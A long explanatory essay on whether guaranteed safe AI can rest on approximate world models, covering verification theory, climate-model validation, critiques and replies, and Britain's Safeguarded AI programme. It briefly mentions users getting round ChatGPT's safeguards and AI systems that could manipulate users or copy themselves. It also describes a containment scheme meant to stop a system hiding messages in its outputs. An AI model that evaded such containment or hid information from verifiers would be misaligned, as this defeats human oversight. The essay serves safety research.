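# Can Safety Guarantees Rest on Verification Against Approximate World Models?

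## What does a proof about an AI system's effects prove?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for making AI systems safe by mathematical proof, or by a calculated limit on the probability of harm. Developers now rely mostly on testing. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They object that testers can miss serious failures, and point out that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months. A proof would also cover the inputs that nobody thought to try.

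Every proposal in the family has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions change its environment. The *safety specification* is a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often a limit on the probability of harm. The *verifier* is the procedure that proves the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

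Computer scientists have been proving things about programs since the 1960s, and the verifier belongs to that tradition. The world model is more of a problem, because any mathematical description of an environment leaves some things out and gets others wrong. A proof about the model therefore applies to the real environment only as far as those errors allow. Weather forecasters and climate scientists have worked for decades with models they know to be wrong, and have learned a good deal about when to rely on them. Their experience is a natural place to look when estimating how far such a proof can be trusted.

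### A tank that must not overflow

A water tank is enough to show the parts at work. Bredereke (2003), in *water level controller*, wrote down a model of one for a university class on safety-critical systems. Water runs in through a valve and drains out. A controller reads the level and signals the valve to open or close, and the valve takes two time units to respond. The model has four phases:

| Phase | Change in level per time unit | Level, start to end | What ends the phase |
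|---|---|---|---|
| Valve open | +1 | 1 to 10 | Level reaches 10; controller signals "close" |
| Valve closing | +1 | 10 to 12 | Two time units pass |
| Valve closed | −2 | 12 to 5 | Level reaches 5; controller signals "open" |
| Valve opening | −2 | 5 to 1 | Two time units pass |

The fourth phase ends with the level at 1 and the valve open, which is where the first phase began. So the cycle repeats, and the level always stays between 1 and 12. If the rim is at 13 and the safety specification is "the level always stays below 13", the system meets it for all time, with a margin of one unit. The table is the world model, and the verifier is a line of arithmetic plus the observation that the cycle repeats. For systems with more branches, programs such as HyTech, for which Bredereke wrote his model, do the same kind of check automatically.

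For an AI system, the controller would be far larger than two rules, perhaps a neural network, and its environment might be a road or a power grid instead of a tank. The result would still be an if-then statement like the one for the tank: if the tank starts at level 1 with the valve open, and if the water and the valve behave as in the table, then the level never reaches 13. In KeYmaera, another verification tool, users type their theorems in this form, with a starting condition, the system's dynamics and a safety condition, according to its user guide. In the guide's sample problem, a controller pushes an object towards zero at speed 4 and chooses the direction again at least once every *c* time units. The tool automatically proves that an object starting less than 4*c* from zero never gets further than 4*c* from it. The proof doesn't establish that an actual object moves at speed 4, which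 is for whoever built the object to check.

A proof about an AI system's effects is a proof about a model of the world. It gives a *model-relative guarantee*, which holds in the world only if the model is right in the relevant respects.

### Outputs and outcomes

Some specifications can be checked without a world model. Suppose the tank's controller must send the "close" signal whenever the gauge reads 10 or more. An engineer can check this from the program's text and the rules of the programming language, without knowing that the program controls a tank. But the program alone isn't enough to show that the water never reaches the rim, because that also depends on how fast water flows and how long a valve takes to shut.

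Dalrymple and colleagues make the same distinction. Without a world model, they write, one can verify only relations between a system's inputs and its outputs, but many of the properties people want are relations between inputs and *outcomes*. One of their examples is a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. The advice is only text, and whether it harms anyone depends on facts about the person who follows it. They therefore rank proposals by the kind of world model used, from none to learned simulators to models derived from physics.

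In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper on nuclear weapons systems, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) described the temptation to fall back on the easier kind of specification. Designers who cannot model the world, or the people in it, specify the system by its internal actions. They end up with a proof that it will raise a certain line by three volts, when they wanted a system that launches a missile only if the attack is real.

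### Wrong start, wrong numbers, wrong equations

The tank's model can fail to match the tank in several ways, and the remedies differ.

The proof may assume the wrong starting state. Suppose an operator switches the controller on when the valve is open and the level is already 11.5. The controller sends the "close" signal at once, but the level rises two more units while the valve shuts, reaching 13.5. Checking the level with a dipstick first would have prevented this. An engineer can also account for the uncertainty by proving that the peak stays below 13 from any starting level below 11.

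The parameter values may be wrong. If the water rises at rate *r* and the valve's delay is *d*, the peak is 10 + *r* × *d*, which gives 12 when *r* is 1 and *d* is 2. If sediment slows the valve until it takes 3.5 time units, the peak is 13.5. Timing the valve would correct the value of *d*. Measurements of *r* and *d* are never exact, but if they put *r* at no more than 1.2 and *d* at no more than 2.4, the peak is at most 12.88, and the proof holds for every pair of values in that range.

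The equations may also be wrong. Suppose a roof gutter that the modeller never noticed empties into the tank during heavy rain, adding one unit of level per time unit. The water then rises at 2 while the valve closes, and the peak is 14. This is *structural model error*, an error in the form of the equations that no choice of parameter values can remove. An engineer who timed the tank in dry weather would find a rate of 1, and more dry-weather timings would only make that estimate more precise. If it rained heavily a twentieth of the time and the engineer pooled all the data, the fitted rate would be 1.05, with very small error bars, but wrong in both kinds of weather. The predicted peak would be 12.1, which looks safe.

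Measuring during a storm can reveal that something is wrong, but it does not supply the missing term. Once someone has added the gutter to the equations, its flow becomes another parameter and the stopwatch is useful again. *Escape from model-land*, by Thompson and the statistician Leonard Smith (2019), gives a mathematical reason why missing terms differ from uncertain parameters. A starting state is a finite list of numbers, so a forecaster can run the model many times, varying the numbers within their error bars, to produce an *ensemble* of runs. The forecaster can vary parameter values in much the same way. The possible equations do not form such a list. There are uncountably many of them, and a handful of alternative models is not a sample from any known distribution over the rest.

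### Weather models and climate models

A weather model is a program that computes how the atmosphere changes over time. It divides the air into a three-dimensional grid of cells and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture of each. It then uses the physics of fluid motion and heat to compute those values a few minutes later, and repeats. It approximates processes smaller than a cell, such as most clouds, with simplified formulas called parameterizations. To get a starting state, forecasters combine the latest readings from ground stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites with the previous forecast, which fills the gaps between instruments. They usually run the model several times from slightly different starting states, which is called an ensemble, and use the spread of the results to judge how certain the forecast is. Forecasts reach a few days ahead, or a couple of weeks at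 most, so forecasters can soon check them against the actual weather. For example, they can count how often it rained on the days they gave a 30% chance of rain.

A climate model simulates the atmosphere in much the same way as a weather model, but usually on a coarser grid and coupled to models of the ocean, sea ice and land surface. Scientists run it for decades or centuries of simulated time under an assumed path of greenhouse gas concentrations. They use it to estimate statistics, such as average temperature or the frequency of heatwaves, and how these change with the gas concentrations, rather than to predict the weather on a particular day. Over such long periods, the results depend much less on the exact starting state than a weather forecast does, and more on the assumed emissions and the treatment of clouds. Modellers check the results against records of the past climate, some of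 which they also used to adjust the model. Governments use the projections to decide on emissions and sea walls long before anyone can check them against the climate they describe.

Thompson and Smith generalize this contrast. In a *weather-like* task, people can compare forecasts with outcomes often and soon. In a *climate-like* task, the outcomes come too late or too rarely to check the forecast before acting on it. They call the imaginary world where the model is perfect "model-land", and they worry that people make decisions as if they were in it. They see two ways out. For weather-like tasks, it is the *out-of-sample test*, which compares the model's predictions with data not used to build or tune it, and is repeated until the forecaster knows where the model is good and where it is poor.

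For climate-like tasks, experts can still judge how the model relates to reality, using how well it reproduces the past as evidence. Their example comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The climate models it assessed gave a 90% range for global temperature in 2100, but the panel judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. Scientists who had worked on those models thus moved just over a quarter of the probability inside the models' range to temperatures outside it.

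Whether a task is weather-like depends more on the question than on the subject. One cycle of Bredereke's tank takes 16.5 time units. If the unit is a minute, the model can be tested against the tank 87 times a day, and an engineer can learn the ordinary peak level within hours. Whether the same tank will survive the worst storm in a century is a climate-like question. The distinction also applies to questions about AI systems. A warehouse robot's minor collisions are frequent enough to count. A claim that a powerful system will cause no catastrophe in twenty years is climate-like, and the first failure to refute it would be the catastrophe the guarantee was meant to exclude.

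### Can anyone verify a model of nature?

If a guarantee depends on the world model being right, it matters whether the world model can be verified too. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that models of natural systems cannot be. They were writing about groundwater and geochemical models, which American agencies were using to argue that a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would be safe.

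They argue that verifying a model means demonstrating that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system, where the premises already include everything that bears on the result. In their example, someone promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains tomorrow. It rains, but she goes out because her mother has died. Her promise was sincere but incomplete. Pure mathematics is closed, and they accept that the mathematical components of a model, or an algorithm inside a program, may be verifiable. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out proofs inside a world model. But a model of an aquifer is open, because nobody knows the permeability of the rock at every point, averaging over a grid cell discards what happens inside it, and the measurements themselves rest on assumptions about instruments and chemistry.

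Agreement with data does not prove that a model is true. Inferring a model's truth from a successful prediction is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since other models may predict the same thing. Two errors may also cancel. Suppose that the water in the tank really rises at 2 and the valve takes 1 time unit to close, while the engineer believes that the water rises at 1 and the valve takes 2. Both versions put the peak at 12, so observing peaks with this valve cannot distinguish them. If someone then fits a valve that is half a time unit slower, the engineer's model gives a peak of 12.5, but the real water reaches the rim at 13.

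Oreskes and colleagues also criticized a common procedure in hydrology, in which modellers tune a model on one half of the data and "verify" it on the other. They observed that the second comparison typically fails and the modellers then tune the model again, so the second half of the data becomes part of the tuning. They cite a review of five studies that compared the predictions of supposedly validated models with what later happened. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, in several cases because their data covered too short a period to show the range of natural conditions.

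On their account, a model can only be confirmed, and confirmation comes in degrees. The more observations agree with a model, and the more varied they are, the more probable it is that the model's conception of the system is sound. They thought models were mainly valuable as guides to further study, and they supposed that the same limits held for many economic and artificial intelligence models.

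The logical part of this argument is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. No empirical claim meets the standard of demonstrated truth. Newton's laws don't meet it, yet they were accurate enough to land a man on the moon, as the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2025) remarks in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. An argument that rules out both Newtonian mechanics and a bad aquifer model cannot help anyone choose between them. The five failed predictions are more worrying, though five is a small number, because the models had passed the tests of the day and still went wrong. Even so, geoscientists did not give up modelling, which *Models in the Geosciences* (Bokulich and Oreskes, 2017) describes as central and indispensable to their field.

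### The same quarrel among programmers

Computer scientists had been through a version of this dispute a few years earlier, and Oreskes and colleagues cite it. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who met to assess the threat doubted it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. The moon had risen, and the radar was picking up reflections from it. Brian Cantwell Smith's paper opens with this incident. Smith thinks a proof of correctness would not have prevented it, because the program did what its designers specified, and they had left the moon out of their model of the sky.

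Smith describes a program, the world, and a model between them. Program verification deals with the relationship between the program and the model. He wrote that there was no theory at all of the relationship between the model and the world. Since the specification is written in the model's terms, a "proof of correctness" shows that two formal descriptions agree, and he proposed calling it a proof of *relative consistency*. A program can also meet its specification without doing what was wanted. For example, a program required to take a number C and find A and B such that A × B = C may, given 14, answer 1 and 14. Similarly, a tank controller that never opens the valve meets the requirement not to overflow. Smith added that simulation does not test the model against the world, because a simulation is built from the same model. Only use in the real setting does, and for a missile defence system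 that would mean an actual attack.

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that one can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a program running on a machine is a physical cause of physical events, and knowledge of those is always uncertain. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". The paper drew a furious response from people who worked on verification.

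The most useful reply came from the logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He granted that the theorems are about a mathematical model of the computer and that one cannot prove mathematically that the model fits, but he argued that the same is true of all applied mathematics. If the fit is good, the theorems correspond to facts, and people can have strong grounds for believing that it is good. Fetzer settled on a milder position than his abstract suggests. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), part of an online discussion, he wrote that proofs give relative and inconclusive evidence about performance and should be one method among several, with more testing as the stakes rise.

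Experience has since favoured the verifiers, at least for computers. Paulson reports how developers test seL4, an operating system kernel with a proof of all its functions. They test the code that the proof assumes to be correct, the configurations it leaves out, timing and performance, and whether the interface is the one people intended. He also reports that researchers found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, a C compiler. As far as he can tell, people do not find bugs in verified code. Testing alone is not a good substitute for proof. An experienced motorist can learn a lot from a short drive about how a car will behave on a steep hill, but Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully and might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

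This record is good because people designed computer chips to behave like their mathematical models. Barwise already saw that it would not extend to everything. He distinguished the correctness of a program from that of a whole computer system, which has to carry out its task in the world. Proving the whole system correct requires a reliable model of the environment as well as of the machine. He noted that many bugs in released software come from situations the designers failed to anticipate. In a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson goes further and claims that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, likewise found that in engineering simulation people can check code and numerical solutions with high confidence, and that the bottleneck is establishing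 whether the mathematical model fits reality.

A proof about an AI system's outputs rests mainly on a model of a computer, which is about as good as models get, while a proof about its effects rests on a model of the environment where they occur. Barwise thought the user was the hardest part of any environment to model, because the model might have to include the user's beliefs, wishes and physical abilities. He called modelling the computer or the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison.

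## How do the proposals deal with models known to be incomplete?

The proposals for guaranteed safe AI all use world models that leave some things out. Dalrymple and colleagues think that the detail a model needs depends on the safety specification and on where the AI system will work. For example, a developer can leave out the weather when showing that a robot arm never moves faster than walking pace. Dalrymple and colleagues do want the model to cover everything relevant to the specification, and most of the dispute over their proposal is about whether anyone can build such a model, or could tell if something relevant was missing.

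### What counts as guaranteed safe

Under their Definition 3.1, an AI system is guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a verifier has produced from a world model and a safety specification. Developers may use several world models, or a probability distribution over many, and the same goes for specifications. Three criteria apply:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by deliberating together. It might limit how many accidents of a given size may happen per year.
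2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. If feasible, it errs on the safe side by allowing for more than can really happen.

Guarantees of different strengths can satisfy this definition. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, gives examples in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A developer might prove that two subsystems never run at the same time, or that the chance of a component exceeding 15°C is at most 1%. A weaker kind of guarantee comes from a calculation that would reach a correct bound if it ran forever. Stopping it after a week yields an estimate, which may be badly off if the calculation has not yet covered a whole class of outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues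 think a strong guarantee needs at least a formula for how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unexamined when the calculation stops.

The tank model without the roof gutter fails the requirement to cover every relevant effect, but the engineer can't learn this from the proof, which contains no mistake. The definition describes a good enough world model but doesn't include a test for whether developers have one.

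### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 5 to rate the ways of getting a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The tank can illustrate all of them.

| Level | World model | What it would mean for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data | An engineer trains a controller on records of past operation and keeps it if the tank doesn't overflow in trials |
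| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network learns to predict the next water level, and the engineer tries out the controller on its predictions |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | An AI system proposes many sets of equations, and the engineer checks that it gives a fair probability to the textbook ones |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | A hydraulic engineer reads every equation and approves it |
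| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A proof connects "+1 per time unit" to the mechanics of water in a pipe |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The controller sends "close" at any reading of 10 or more, whatever the water does |

A causal model describes which readings tend to occur together and what would happen if someone intervened, for example by forcing a valve shut.

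Neither Level 0 nor Level 5, the bottom and top of the scale, uses a world model. Level 0 relies on assumptions that nobody has written down. Level 5 makes no assumptions about the world, so it gives the strongest assurance but only for the most limited claims. For example, its specification can't require that the tank never overflow, because in some possible world a fire hose is filling it.

Engineers have written world models by hand where they know or control the operating environment, as with aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues put this approach at Level 4 or 5, which seems too high. A hand-written model of traffic comes with no proof from physics, and by their own wording it would be at Level 3.

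They doubt that people can write accurate enough models by hand for an AI system that deals with human users, the economy or an ecosystem, and suggest that other AI systems do the work. A language model could write probabilistic programs, which simulate a process by drawing random numbers and which people can read much as they read other code. They expect the main difficulty to be getting these programs to predict accurately. Another option is Bayesian learning, which assigns probabilities to many candidate theories and revises them as data arrive. The exact calculation takes far too long, but a neural network can approximate it, and with more computing power the approximation should converge on the exact answer. Even the exact answer, however, only ranks the theories the AI system considered. If none of them includes a gutter, more computing won't add one, and checking the theories against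 the textbook won't reveal the omission if the textbook leaves out the gutter too.

The most ambitious option is to derive the model from physics. Its proponents argue that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and that the specification can require staying within them. The computation would be immense, so they suggest building models in layers, the way scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms.

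A single system can combine rigorous models of its sensors with weaker models of the people around it, as the proposed self-driving car does. The car's world model is a set of driving scenarios that describe the vehicle's other components, road users, the weather and passengers' preferences. Developers learn some of this model from data. Outside those scenarios, the car has to meet only a core set of safety rules instead of the full specification. A backup system maintains these rules under weaker assumptions, and a runtime monitor determines when to switch to it. This is a practical way to handle an incomplete model, provided that the monitor detects unfamiliar situations.

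### Is the world too complicated to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection themselves and mention chaotic dynamics as one reason to believe it. One of their answers is that a system dangerous enough to worry about would itself need accurate models. Unlike their other answers, which apply to any system, this one applies only to AI systems that plan.

The proposals say that a world model can and should include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee weakens as the model gets less reliable. The tank example shows how this can work. Suppose the engineer suspects an unknown extra inflow of up to one unit per time unit. The water could then rise at 2 units per time unit while the valve closes and peak at 14, so the old controller fails the check. Sending the "close" signal at 8 instead of 10 lowers the worst-case peak to 12. The engineer loses two units of storage, but the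 guarantee now holds even if an undiscovered gutter adds water at up to the suspected rate.

But to do this, the engineer needed a limit on the extra inflow. With the valve shut, the level falls by 2 per time unit, so a lasting extra inflow above 2 would overflow the tank whatever the controller did, and no proof is possible in a model that allows it. Somebody has to decide how large the omissions could be, and verification can't settle this because it takes the limit as an input. Using probabilities doesn't remove the need for such a decision. A footnote in the paper gives a way to discount a guarantee when there is reason to think that the model errs with at most some probability at each step. For a weather-like task, a forecaster can estimate that probability by counting past errors. For a climate-like task, it comes from expert judgement, as it did when the IPCC put more probability outside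 the range of its models. That judgement may be good, but a rigorous proof can't make the guarantee more reliable than the judgement.

Their more general reply is that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. For example, if a self-driving car covers a million miles in testing without trouble, one might conclude that it fails less than once in a million miles, but this assumes that other drivers won't get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them. A model can also be useful without being complete. By the figures they cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade, even though engineers' models of bridges are simplified too. However, bridge builders could learn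 from frequent collapses, which made theirs a weather-like task.

A written model makes explicit only the assumptions its authors thought of, so the claim about explicitness is only partly right. Bredereke's table, for example, has a row for each phase of the valve but none for the assumption that there is no gutter. A reader would notice that assumption only by thinking of gutters. Another engineer might well do so, which is a good reason to prefer models that people can audit over the black-box simulators at Level 1.

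Different methods also rest on different assumptions. A trial on a real road includes potholes and drunk drivers that nobody described in advance, so it can expose an omission that a proof would inherit. Developers should therefore use both trials and proofs, and Dalrymple and colleagues do describe their approach in places as complementary to others. But this doesn't show that all assumptions are equally risky. Ammann makes the more careful claim that it isn't clear that guaranteed safe AI needs more assumptions than other approaches, or more contentious ones. Whether it does has to be settled case by case.

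### Missing rules and missing data

Andrew Dickson, whose criticism Ammann answers at length, thinks that world models good enough for strong guarantees are out of reach for the AI threats that matter most. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules from which a verifier could deduce what an AI system will do to a human body. Even with perfect rules, he argues, a verifier would need detailed measurements of the starting state, which we don't have. To show how far off this is, he cites two results from biology. In 2022 a team simulated a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data.

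He warns against taking comfort from existing successes of formal verification. Engineers used it on the software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the program was free of internal faults, not anything about the landing. He expects that any guarantees about AI systems will likewise concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world.

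Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, makes a broader complaint in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says there are gaps between the properties people want, the specification they write, the program that implements it and the reality it runs in. A developer who proves a system safe relative to a world model still has to convince him that the model matches the world, so, in his words, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather the developer spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He also thinks that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks its advocates claim too much.

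Steve Omohundro, one of several co-authors who have replied, disputes that the rules are missing. He says physicists have a theory that fits experiments extremely well at everyday energies and gravitational fields, and engineers have tested models of fluids, materials and circuits based on it. He also points out that one can prove things about a system without simulating it. For example, a mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k* obeys the equation *m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*kx*. Its total energy, *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*², never changes. Since the first term can't be negative, the mass never gets further than √(2*E*/*k*) from the centre.

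The spring example shows which omissions matter. The equation leaves out friction, but friction drains energy, so the mass swings less and the bound still holds. If something outside keeps pushing the mass, the energy can grow and the bound can fail, so the proof depends on the model being right about outside pushes.

Basic physics is less helpful for modelling living things. Biologists learn how livers behave by experimenting on them, not by deriving their behaviour from particle physics. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in another footnote that whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that no one could deduce from physics alone.

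Ammann argues that an exact prediction would require complete measurements of the starting state, but a safety proof usually needs only a limit, such as "the temperature stays below 50". Such a limit can hold even if the modelers know little about the details. She gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but approximating it with three extra springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most humans. She adds that this approximation has no certified limit on its error. The robot therefore shows that a crude model can be good enough to win, which is a lower standard than a guarantee.

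Joar Skalse, joint first author of the paper with Dalrymple, observes that people already rely on guarantees from models that aren't entirely accurate, as in cryptography and aircraft control. He expects richer world models to be hard to build, but no harder than the problems facing other approaches to AI safety. His examples partly support him. A cryptographer's model of the world is very small, covering only what the attacker can see and how much the attacker can compute, so its guarantees don't extend to an attacker who measures the chip's power consumption.

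### How much biology does a safe DNA synthesizer need?

The two sides have argued most concretely about machines that make DNA to order, which someone might use to produce a pathogen. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that such machines come with proofs of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean a proof that the DNA itself is safe for humans, and said such a proof would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson thought it would require simulating the virus inside a whole human body for years.

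Omohundro answered that they had meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. This needs a model of the machine and of anyone who might tamper with it, but not of the human body. The problem has moved, as Hatfield-Dodds said, because the board still has to answer the biological question. But biologists can read and correct the board's list. The drawback is that nobody can make a new therapy until the board has approved its sequence.

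Ammann describes a more ambitious check to show that a virus can't infect a human. One would pair every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, then model a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius for each pair to see whether the viral protein could help the virus get in. The virus passes if no pair allows entry. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she admits that it is too hard for present tools, though it is far less ambitious than simulating a body. It relies on the biological claim that viruses have no other way in, and it covers only infection. A sequence can do harm without infecting anybody, for example by coding for a toxin or causing a disease in crops.

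### Guarantees, estimates and scope

Dickson also objects to the word "guarantee". He says people can estimate how often a drone will crash, but advocates of guaranteed safe AI want proofs of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe, a researcher who now works on the British programme described below, replied that the approach doesn't rely on a 0% failure rate, because the safety specification may itself involve probabilities of harm. Ammann also rejects the choice between certainty and mere estimates. They are right about what the paper proposes, but part of Dickson's objection still holds, because a proved limit of 1% on the probability of harm is guaranteed only relative to the model and remains an estimate for the real world.

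Ammann also claims a narrower scope for the approach than the 2024 paper she co-wrote. In her view, it works best in domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It fits poorly where the result depends on what particular people do, unless their actions average out over a large population. She doesn't think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because language is too open. The 2024 paper's examples include a household robot and a medical diagnosis agent whose world model includes a model of the human body.

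This makes the claim easier to believe, but it weakens the connection between two arguments. Advocates point to grids and aircraft to show that the method can work, but to show that it is needed they point to AI systems that could manipulate their users or copy themselves to other computers. Ammann connects the two arguments through containment. The dangerous system is kept isolated, and only outputs that pass the verifier are released, such as a schedule for a power grid. The world model then has to describe only the grid, which is feasible, and not the AI. To stop the system from hiding a message in its schedule, she suggests also requiring a proof that the schedule is the only correct one. The system can then only answer or decline, which conveys a single bit of information. The plan is coherent, but it depends on the system having no other way to affect the world, and most tasks don't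 have just one correct answer. For those tasks, she would limit the system's freedom to choose among the answers.

Hatfield-Dodds is right that a world model moves the problem to checking the world model itself, but that can help a great deal. An expert can check a model of a power grid far more easily than the weights of a neural network. It is much less clear that anyone could check a model of a human patient.

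### An impossibility theorem

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify general AI as safe while always being correct, never missing a safe system and finishing in reasonable time. This seems to rule out such a guarantee whatever world model is used. He assumes that the AI is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, and that the verifier must cope with every program of this kind. His main tool is Rice's theorem, from 1953. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. To answer the objection that real computers are finite, he cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for certifying safety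 across all finite machines at once. He extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves, where no algorithm can always tell whether a safe system will stay safe after its next change.

These results concern computability, not model error. The programs in the theorems have inputs and outputs but no environment, so the theorems would hold even if the world model were perfect. They also pose only a limited problem for guaranteed safe AI, because its verifier doesn't have to decide whether every program is safe. It can reject any program it fails to prove safe, though this means rejecting some safe systems, and developers can design systems to be easy to verify, as Omohundro recommends. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one can verify a fixed, finite system at a given moment. He regards such restrictions as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness, which is fair, but engineers routinely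 make these sacrifices.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has backed the approach with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI, whose first director was Dalrymple. The programme originally had three parts. The first was to fund a language and platform for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs. The second was to use frontier AI to help experts model complicated real-world systems, and to train controllers that a verifier could check. The third was to demonstrate the result in real applications. The programme centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

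Some of the early projects model systems that people designed and whose workings they can at least describe. The University of Oxford (2025) announced a project to check AI systems that automate business processes, using probabilistic models of those processes and PRISM, an existing verification tool. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, describes another team that interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and then built mathematical models of how the chains operate.

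On 28 November 2025, ARIA announced a change of course in an interview with Dalrymple, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. Shortly before applications closed, it had cancelled a competition to choose a team to develop specialized AI for the programme. Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that frontier models would probably soon have many of the abilities he had meant to fund, and that he would more likely than not have chosen no team. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the language and platform.

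ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, and made cybersecurity the main focus. The first-round projects would run to their scheduled end. The programme had originally aimed to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI to users than a general-purpose chat service. That aim made sense if the riskiest AI might not become openly available, but ARIA believed rapid progress had ruled this out. Dalrymple then became technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. Her programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, adds a political reason for the change. The programme had hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Timely international agreement on this had become less likely, so she turned to making society more resilient.

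None of these reasons is a failure of world models. ARIA says its conviction in the vision is unchanged, and Ammann still plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. But some of the evidence will come later than planned, if at all, because the cancelled round would have funded attempts at guarantees about physical systems.

A complete world model is much easier to build for cybersecurity. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that in "pure cyber" attackers can only send bits through wires, so the ways of attacking are limited and people can in principle describe them all. The obstacle has been the labour of verification, which took about 27 person-years for the 9,300 lines of the seL4 kernel. AI can now do much of the search for proofs, and a small, trusted program can check a proof no matter who or what found it. On a 2025 benchmark,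 language models given only a specification wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny and 27% in Lean.

Even here the model is incomplete, because pure cyber excludes attackers who deceive an employee, exploit a badly configured system, tamper with a supplier's product or measure a chip's physical emissions. ARIA cites estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks, and wants other defences for the rest. It also warns that a specification may be incomplete and that the description of the attacker may miss real ways into the system. It therefore planned to pay a separate "red team" to break what the other teams had proved secure. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks building and proving, the red team attacks for a week, and the builders spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing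 the next target. Like weather forecasts, the programs' security claims therefore get regular out-of-sample tests, in this case every two months.

ARIA had expected to fund three to six teams of builders. It has since chosen eight projects, for £22 million in total. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA was still accepting proposals, with a cut-off of 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

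Ammann also hopes to apply the tools to scientific models, such as those of climate and weather, epidemics, ecology and the economy. She wants to make these models easier to audit, combine and use in important decisions, rather than to certify autonomous systems in these fields. Because the evidence is varied and the causes are uncertain, she writes, this may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". She doesn't say what consistency would involve, but presumably a verifier would check that the parts of a climate model agree with one another and with the data, without certifying that the model is true of the climate. That would resemble the relative consistency that Brian Cantwell Smith described for programs.

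## How does model error add up over many steps?

Neither side in the dispute over guaranteed safe AI expects a perfect world model. But even a model that is nearly always right may support only a weak guarantee, because most safety specifications cover many steps and an error at any step can invalidate the proof. How fast the guarantee weakens depends on the kind of error and on whether later steps increase or reduce that error.

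### A small chance of error at each step

Dalrymple and colleagues use the simplest bound in their footnote on discounting a guarantee. If a verifier has proved that an AI system meets its specification for *n* steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step, then the system should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

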